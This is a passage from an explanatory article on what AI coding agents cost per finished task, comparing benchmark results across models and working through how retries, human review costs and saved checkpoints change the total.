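| Model | Cost per attempt | Tasks resolved | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | $4.20 | 3% | $140 |
| GLM-5.2 | $7.70 | 2% | $385 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $15.30 | 14% | $109 |

Claude Opus 5 was the most expensive model per attempt but the cheapest per resolved task. It cost 3.6 times as much per attempt as MiniMax M3 and resolved 4.7 times as many tasks. This result is fragile, because one more success would have lowered MiniMax M3's cost to $105 per resolved task.

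A stronger model can gain this much only where the weaker one nearly always fails. If a cheap model succeeds 2% of the time, a better one can succeed up to 50 times as often, which can justify a far higher price. If the cheap model succeeds 50% of the time, a better one can succeed at most twice as often, so it costs more per finished task if each attempt costs more than twice as much.

In LoLBench, Peng and colleagues gave three agents the same tasks along with a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of its functions, which made the work much easier.

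| Agent | Resolved, proposal only | Cost per finished task | Resolved, with the extra detail | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | $109 | 34% | $45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | $390 | 25% | $43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | $50 | 17% | $5 |

The cost per attempt hardly changed for the first two agents, so almost all of their saving came from succeeding more often. DeepSeek V4 Flash already looked cheapest with the proposal alone, but that figure relies on a single success. Its lead is much more convincing with the extra detail, which brought 17 successes. That detail came from a finished solution, and in real work a developer or another agent would have to produce it.

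A small bug-fixing test from November 2026 also favours the cheap models. According to Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, the technology publication VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in an 8,400-line program it uses to process survey answers. Four models had three attempts at each bug.

| Model | Attempts passed | Total cost | Cost per passed attempt |
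|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 of 15 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 15 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 of 15 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 of 15 | $1 | $0.25 |

All four models fixed the easiest bug every time, so paying more for a model did not improve the result on that bug. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by one attempt, which is too small a difference to show that either is better.

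### Costs in November 2026

Prices per token are a poor guide to what a task will cost. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but Claude Fable 5.2 cost about seven and a half times as much per task as GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode, Cognition's test of whether a maintainer would merge a change. The scores and costs below come from Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, and the last column divides one by the other.

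| Model | FrontierCode score | Cost per task | Cost divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.6% | $44.70 | $98 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 44.2% | $5.97 | $14 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 43.8% | $1.29 | $3 |

OpenAI made the comparison between its own two models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and tested both at their highest reasoning settings. FrontierCode gives partial credit, so the last column isn't exactly the cost of a finished task. If every attempt that clears the blockers scores at least 70%, as on Artificial Analysis' version, Claude Fable 5.2 would cost between $69 and $98 per successful attempt and GPT-6.2 Sol between $2 and $3, a gap far too large for the scoring to explain.

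Artificial Analysis also publishes the cost per task of its Intelligence Index, which covers science and general knowledge work as well as programming. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting ranked first on the index and cost $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, matched the score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost.

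Artificial Analysis (2026) found on 9 September that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its Coding Agent Index at about 60% of the cost per task, because it used fewer tokens than any other agent. In May, using an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of $0.07 per task for the standard version of Composer 2.5, compared with $4.10 and $4.82 for agents that scored three or four points higher.

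A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 cost 40% less per token than Claude Opus 4.8 but more per Intelligence Index task ($2.29 compared with $1.97). It generated more text than its predecessor, and on some office tasks it went through about three times as many rounds of work.

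Among models on sale at the same time, the strongest usually cost more per finished task when cheaper models can also do the work, but they can cost less when the cheaper ones almost always fail. Newer models often finish more tasks than older ones and cost less per finished task. On SWE-Milestone, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved twice as many milestones as GPT-5.2-Codex, at about a third of the cost per resolved milestone.

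### When the division gives the wrong answer

Total spending divided by the number of successes gives the average amount already spent per success. It is a less safe guide to what retrying a task until it is done will cost, because that prediction assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success and that something reliably recognises a success.

An agent's repeated attempts often fail on the same tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing each of half its tasks and a 10% chance on each of the others. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives two attempts per finished task. But the easy tasks need 1.1 attempts each and the hard ones need ten, which is 5.6 on average. If some tasks are impossible for the agent, it won't finish them all regardless of spending. In the VentureBeat test, none of the four models ever fixed the hardest bug, which consisted of two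 errors that hid each other.

Real agents show the same pattern. On a set of coding tasks from Snorkel AI, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 61.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 74.1% at least once in five attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 99% at least once in five. For every 100 tasks, first attempts finish about 62, or one per 1.6 attempts. Up to four retries on each remaining task finish about 13 more, or one per nine to twelve attempts. After a failure or two, it would usually make more sense to try a different model or a clearer request.

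The cost of a finished task also depends on which attempts are counted. Snorkel AI found that Claude Fable 5.1 generated 58% fewer tokens than Claude Opus 5, but only in successful runs. Claude Fable 5.1 failed more often, and its failed runs used tokens too.

Without a reliable checker, cheap attempts can become expensive. A user who runs Claude Opus 5 on a LoLBench task until it succeeds should expect about seven attempts, six of them wrong. Benchmarks have hidden tests that pick out the right one, but a company usually has to pay a person to do it. If reviewing an attempt costs v, then

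cost per finished task = (cost per attempt + v) / success rate.

In the VentureBeat test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about 7 cents an attempt and Claude Opus 5.5 about $1.93. If reviewing each attempt cost $10, a finished fix would cost about $38 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $20 with Claude Opus 5.5. The two models cost the same per finished fix when a review costs around $1.40, which buys perhaps a minute or two of a programmer's time. Artificial Analysis likewise says its cost figures cover only the charges for using the model, not supervision. With only 15 attempts per model, the exact figures are very uncertain, but a user who has to read every attempt has a good reason to pay for a model that fails less often.

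This calculation still assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If some wrong code gets through, the total should also include the cost of repairing it later, which none of these benchmarks measures.

### Restarts and checkpoints

Much of the waste comes from finding an error late, and the product rule can show how much. If only a test at the end can reveal an error, a task of n steps that each succeed with probability p takes an average of n/p^n steps to finish, including failed attempts. For a 100-step task with a 95% chance of success at each step, the average is about 16,900 steps.

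Now suppose the agent notices every error immediately but has to start again from the beginning. Let E(k) be the average number of steps it takes to get k in a row right. The agent first has to get k − 1 right, and then it takes one more step. With probability 1 − p, that step fails and the agent is back at the start:

E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(k).

Solving for E(k) gives (E(k − 1) + 1)/p. Since E(0) is zero, E(1) is 1/p, E(2) is 1/p + 1/p², and so on. Adding up the series for n steps gives

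E(n) = (p^−n − 1) / (1 − p).

The same task then takes about 3,360 steps, a fifth of the first figure. The agent no longer finishes attempts that have already failed, but it still discards a lot of good work.

If an agent can keep the finished steps and repeat only the one that failed, each step takes an average of 1/p tries and the task takes n/p, or about 105, steps. Between these extremes, the agent could run its tests after every ten steps, save the code if they pass, and return to the last saved version if they fail. A block of ten then takes an average of 10/p^10, or 16.7, steps, and the whole task takes 167.

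| When the agent finds an error | Where it resumes | Average steps | Cost at 10 cents a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the last step | At the beginning | 16,900 | $1,690 |
| Immediately | At the beginning | 3,360 | $336 |
| At the end of each block of ten | At the start of the block | 167 | $17 |
| Immediately | At the failed step | 105 | $11 |

Saving working versions helps more here than noticing every error immediately. Even if each test run took as much work as five steps, the agent that tests every ten steps would need about 250 steps in total, less than a tenth of the number needed when it restarts from the beginning each time. The saving is modest on a short task. With a 95% success rate per step, a 20-step task takes an average of 36 steps with restarts and 21 without.

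The figures for saved work assume that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. If each attempt to fix a failed step succeeded just 30% of the time, the total would rise only from 105 steps to 117, because one step in twenty needs fixing. Errors that the agent can't fix at all are much worse, and on BOBA many errors remained after eight rounds of attempted repair.

The saving also depends on tests that detect the error. Agents on FeatureArc seldom noticed their earlier errors, so an agent that relied on its own judgment would often save a faulty version and carry on from it.
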